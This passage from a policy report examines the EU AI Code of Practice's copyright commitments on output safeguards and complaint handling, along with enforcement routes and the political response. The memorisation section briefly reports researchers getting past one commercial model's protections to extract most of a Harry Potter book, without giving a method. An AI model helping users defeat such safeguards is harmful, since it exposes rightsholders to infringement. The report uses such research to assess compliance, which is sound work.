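The French news site Mediapart tested a model much more relevant to the pledge, Mistral Large 3. It came out in December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Mistral AI*, several months after Mistral signed the Code. In February 2026, Mediapart accused Mistral of training it on protected works without permission. OECD's *Mistral AI Accused of Massive Copyright Infringement in Model Training* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes thousands of books, songs and articles and says the model reproduced substantial portions of protected works. It also says Mistral scraped websites that had opted out, which would fall under Measure 1.3. The summary doesn't give the amount of text reproduced from each work or the number of attempts needed, both of which would matter in judging the safeguards.

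The works included *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral told AFP that it respects opt-outs and "deploys safeguards" against including copyrighted material. It added that some of the works were especially popular and "duplicated many times online", which made them hard to exclude completely from the training data.

Mistral's answer is plausible, particularly for books that people quote all over the web. But it concerns the training data, while Measure 1.4 covers the model's outputs. Famous books are also the easiest to test for before release, and a company can add their text to a filter's index without finding every copy online. So if Mediapart's account is right, the difficulty of cleaning the data doesn't explain why the model could still reproduce these books at length.

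*The Little Prince* also shows how hard it is to define an infringing output. The book is out of copyright in most of the EU but still protected in France, which extends the term for authors who died in wartime service. Output that reproduces a page of it could therefore infringe copyright in France while being lawful in Germany.

Mediapart's findings make a breach of Measure 1.4 plausible but do not prove it. The case would be stronger if the findings also held for many lesser-known books, or if Mistral turned out not to have tested for memorisation at all.

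### Measurements of memorisation

Researchers at Stanford and Yale tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The Decoder reports that they extracted 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. These percentages count long passages that match the book almost word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

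For a company that has promised proportionate safeguards, Gemini's 76.8% is arguably harder to defend than Claude's 95.8%. The researchers had to overcome Claude's protections to get the text, but didn't have to defeat any safeguard in Gemini, so Claude would have been more likely to refuse an ordinary user. They didn't have to defeat any safeguard in Grok either, but its result can't count against a pledge on outputs because xAI never signed the copyright chapter.

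All four models were on the market before August 2025, and the tests took place at the very start of the AI Office's lenient first year. The tests show how much protected text the signatories' models contained when the Code was new, but do not cover models released since.

Meta's Llama 3.1 is a rough example of what happens when a company publishes a model's weights. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* describes a 2025 study of how much of the book the model had memorised. The 42% isn't comparable with the figures for the commercial models, because it covers passages that Llama was likely to continue correctly for a few dozen words, rather than text that researchers extracted in one long run. Meta has made no pledge under the Code, but a signatory that published a similar model would have no way to filter text from the book out of the output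 of downloaded copies.

The difference between GPT-4.1 and Gemini may be the most useful result for a rightsholder. Measure 1.4 sets no benchmark, but a developer whose model reproduces most of a book will find it hard to argue that nothing better was technically possible if another large developer's model stops after a chapter.

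## Rightsholders' criticism and the means of enforcement

On 30 July 2025, twenty days after the Code was published, 40 organisations representing authors, performers, publishers, producers and other rightsholders rejected it. Their *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (IFPI, 2025) also covers the Commission's guidelines for providers and its template for training-data summaries. IFPI represents the recording industry, and the other signatories include newspaper publishers, actors' unions and literary translators.

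The organisations called the package "a missed opportunity" and said the Commission had largely ignored feedback from the people Article 53 was supposed to protect. They denied that the Code strikes a fair balance and asked the Commission to revisit the package and enforce Article 53 "in a meaningful way". The list of names shows how widespread the discontent was, but the organisations didn't discuss the complaint mechanism or the output safeguards individually in their statement.

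Culture Action Europe, which took part in the working group on copyright, was less negative. It pointed out that the final text had changed almost all the relevant measures from "best" or "reasonable" efforts into commitments. The exceptions were publishing the copyright policy and protecting a site's visibility in search results. The change is a gain because a company that promises only to make an effort can excuse a failure by showing that it tried.

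### Companies judge complaints against themselves

Under Measure 1.5, the company accused of breaking a commitment decides whether it did. The coalition that called the draft complaints process "an empty gesture" in March 2025 also objected to its lack of consequences. A year later, in a resolution on copyright and AI, the European Parliament (2026) urged signatories to operate an "accessible, time-bound complaint mechanism that provides effective redress", although the Code requires neither a deadline nor redress.

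The best defence of starting with an internal complaint is that only the company can look up what its crawler did, and it can correct a faulty setting in days, while a lawsuit takes years. The rightsholder can still sue afterwards. These are good reasons for an internal procedure, but they don't explain why the Code offers no independent review when the company rejects a complaint.

### The standards are vague

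Culture Action Europe also criticised some of the wording. For example, signatories only have to obey opt-out signals other than robots.txt if a standards body has adopted them or they have broad agreement at EU level. If the newspaper in Ghent used a newer signal, it might not know whether a crawler that ignored the signal had broken a commitment. The Commission is working with companies and rightsholders on which signals should qualify.

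Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI platform requirements pose challenges to rights holders* reports that AI companies also consider the Code's burdens vague, as well as unrealistic and costly. Vague standards make it hard for rightsholders to prove a breach and for companies to be sure they have done enough.

In its formal reply to the Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission defends the Code as a "dynamic and flexible instrument" and expects to add more refined technical solutions as experience grows. This is a fair answer for Measure 1.4, since any fixed limit on copied text would block some lawful quotations and miss some infringements. The Parliament itself wants measures against infringing outputs to leave room for quotation, criticism, parody and private use.

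This argument is a much weaker defence of Measure 1.5, because how quickly a company can answer a letter doesn't depend on the state of AI research. The drafters could have set a two-month deadline for replies.

### Rightsholders can't see enough

The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argued in August 2025 that they would learn too little from the training-data summaries to enforce their rights. According to Piracy Monitor, the Alliance's analysis used Books3, a collection of books that Meta used to train its first Llama model. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text. Books3 was at most 85 gigabytes out of roughly 4,700, or less than 2%, so Meta wouldn't have to name it if it put the same model on the European market today.

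Providers also only have to list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, by amount of data. The Alliance expects this to leave out many sites in smaller languages.

In its reply to the Parliament, the Commission says it recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, more about their use of works from particular websites, but this is voluntary. The Commission also points to the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, under which courts can order the disclosure of certain information. A rightsholder complaining about a crawler may already have the main evidence in its own server logs.

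The argument is strongest for Measure 1.4, where the lyricist in Vienna has to connect the chatbot's output to its training data. But better summaries would not help with every complaint. If an author learned that a signatory had downloaded Books3, that would not by itself show a breach of Measure 1.2 or 1.3, because those measures cover only crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. The information would probably be more useful in court than in a complaint.

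### Signing may give cover without changing conduct

A company could sign the Code, have an easier relationship with the AI Office and change little about how it operates. Culture Action Europe comes close to this argument when it calls for "close and cautious monitoring" of how the Code works in practice.

Signing the code does not protect a company from a copyright claim, as the legal affairs committee repeated in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). Signing does help a company in its dealings with the AI Office, but that benefit depends on the company keeping its commitments. Article 101 does not require those commitments to reduce a fine, so a company that signed and then broke them could presumably fare worse than one that had never signed.

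OpenAI and Google now have forms for complaints under the copyright chapter, which is some evidence that their conduct has changed. It is much harder to tell whether signing the code has changed how they train their models.

### What the AI Office can do

Article 89 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to monitor providers, including their adherence to "approved codes of practice". A broken pledge alone can't lead to a fine, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for intentionally or negligently infringing the Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. But a broken pledge can be evidence of an infringement. If a company never reads its complaints, for instance, the AI Office may suspect that it doesn't apply its copyright policy, which would breach Article 53(1)(c).

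The Commission has had four main powers since 2 August 2026. The last column of the table gives examples of how it might apply them to the two pledges.

| Article | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask how many complaints a company received and how long it took to answer them |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that may include its weights | Test how often the model reproduces song lyrics, with and without the output filter |
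| 93 | Request corrective measures | Ask for better safeguards or a working complaint procedure |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalise a company that had no real copyright policy |

Rightsholders receive no part of the fines. The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

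The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The AI Office can therefore put pressure on a company even where the pledge itself is vague. A company may be able to dispute what a "reasonable time" is, but it could be fined for falsely telling the AI Office that it answers every complaint.

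The European Commission is unlikely to start with fines. Its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the "first tool of choice", with stronger powers available if talks are not enough. In the most serious cases, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The page concerns the most advanced models and their risks, but the AI Office may well handle copyright the same way.

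The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. It has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach this period starts on the day the breach ends. Investigative steps such as an information request restart the five years, but the total is normally limited to ten years.

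The Commission proposed further procedural rules on 12 October 2026, but these concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, rather than the models inside them. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the draft covers systems that a company builds on its own model and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It deals with access to evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. They would apply to an investigation of a chatbot as a product, but the duty to have a copyright policy falls on the model's provider and remains under the July regulation.

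### Who may complain to the AI Office

The AI Act gives rightsholders no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a provider's copyright policy. Article 85, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, does allow any person or organisation to report a suspected infringement of the Act, but to the relevant market surveillance authority. This is the public body that checks whether products follow the rules.

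The AI Office has an online form for such complaints about the AI systems it supervises directly. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to individuals and organisations, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to have a copyright policy. It also excludes complaints about infringements of other EU laws and national laws. The lyricist therefore can't use it to report that the chatbot's safeguards are inadequate or that its output infringes her copyright.

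A separate channel accepts complaints about copyright policies, but only from downstream providers, who have a right to complain under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint.

If the newspaper in Ghent built a chatbot for searching its archive on the signatory's model, it would probably qualify as a downstream provider and could complain about the signatory's copyright policy. A newspaper that had refused to use the model couldn't complain, even if the crawler had copied just as many of its articles. The Commission must also hear a downstream provider before closing proceedings that began with its complaint, while the July regulation gives rightsholders no similar right.

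Few businesses may want to use this channel against a supplier they depend on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that complainants must give their names and that the company under investigation can get access to the file.

The AI Office also has a whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to an AI provider. An employee who knew that nobody at the provider read rightsholders' complaints could try to report it there. Such a report might qualify because the tool covers violations that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, and intellectual property is a fundamental right under the EU's Charter.

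A rightsholder can write to the AI Office, and the Office can investigate on its own initiative. But nothing in the AI Act entitles the rightsholder to an investigation or a decision.

### The first information requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes that the requests were less simple than the title suggested. He says the Office now expects providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risks.

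Mätzler doesn't name the companies or describe any questions about copyright. There is no known fine, corrective measure or formal proceeding over a provider's copyright policy, and no public finding that a signatory has broken Measure 1.4 or 1.5. Since the powers are only four months old and the AI Office prefers to start with private talks, the lack of public action is weak evidence about whether companies are keeping their pledges.

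### Going to court

A national court can grant remedies that the complaint mechanism and the AI Office cannot, including injunctions and damages. GEMA won both against OpenAI, subject to appeal. The lyricist could bring similar claims in Austria without showing that the company's safeguards were inadequate in general. If the chatbot output her lyrics, the court would ask whether that infringed her copyright.

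A songwriter who sued on her own would have to pay for lawyers and perhaps technical experts, and could wait years for a final judgment. A body like GEMA can spread those costs over many members, but for her they may be out of proportion to the value of one song.

Rightsholders also can't take every broken pledge to court. The Code gives them no right to sue over a missing contact point, for example, so they depend on the AI Office to act.

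### The political response

The Parliament adopted its non-binding resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The Parliament welcomed the Code's "direction of travel", including on complaint handling, but noted "remaining shortcomings". It wanted better complaint mechanisms, publication of signatories' copyright policies, and robust enforcement of the copyright chapter by the AI Office.

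The Parliament also asked the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that a company has used protected works if it hasn't fully met the resolution's transparency obligations. The burden of proof would then shift from the lyricist to the company, which would have to show that it didn't use her song. If she won, the company would also pay her reasonable legal costs. For a rightsholder with little money and no access to the training data, these changes would probably help far more than a deadline for answering complaints.

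ECSA (2026), an alliance of composers and songwriters that had signed the July 2025 statement, welcomed the resolution on the day of the vote. It called on the Commission to take the recommendations into account.

In a cautious reply, the Commission promised a study of how technology can prevent, detect and remove infringing AI output without affecting lawful uses, and said the results would feed into the Code's copyright measures. This could eventually clarify which safeguards count as "appropriate". The Commission also promised to look into ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement and help them obtain information. It did not commit to the presumption or respond to the request for a time-bound complaint mechanism.

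On 29 September 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on possible changes to copyright rules, including those on AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). It closed on 3 November. One part of its questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, covered licensing and enforcing copyright in relation to generative AI.

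New legislation would need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, which usually takes years. The Code is easier to change, and its first regular review is due by the summer of 2027. The Code could therefore set a deadline for complaints well before any law established a presumption of use, though companies would be free to refuse the new version.
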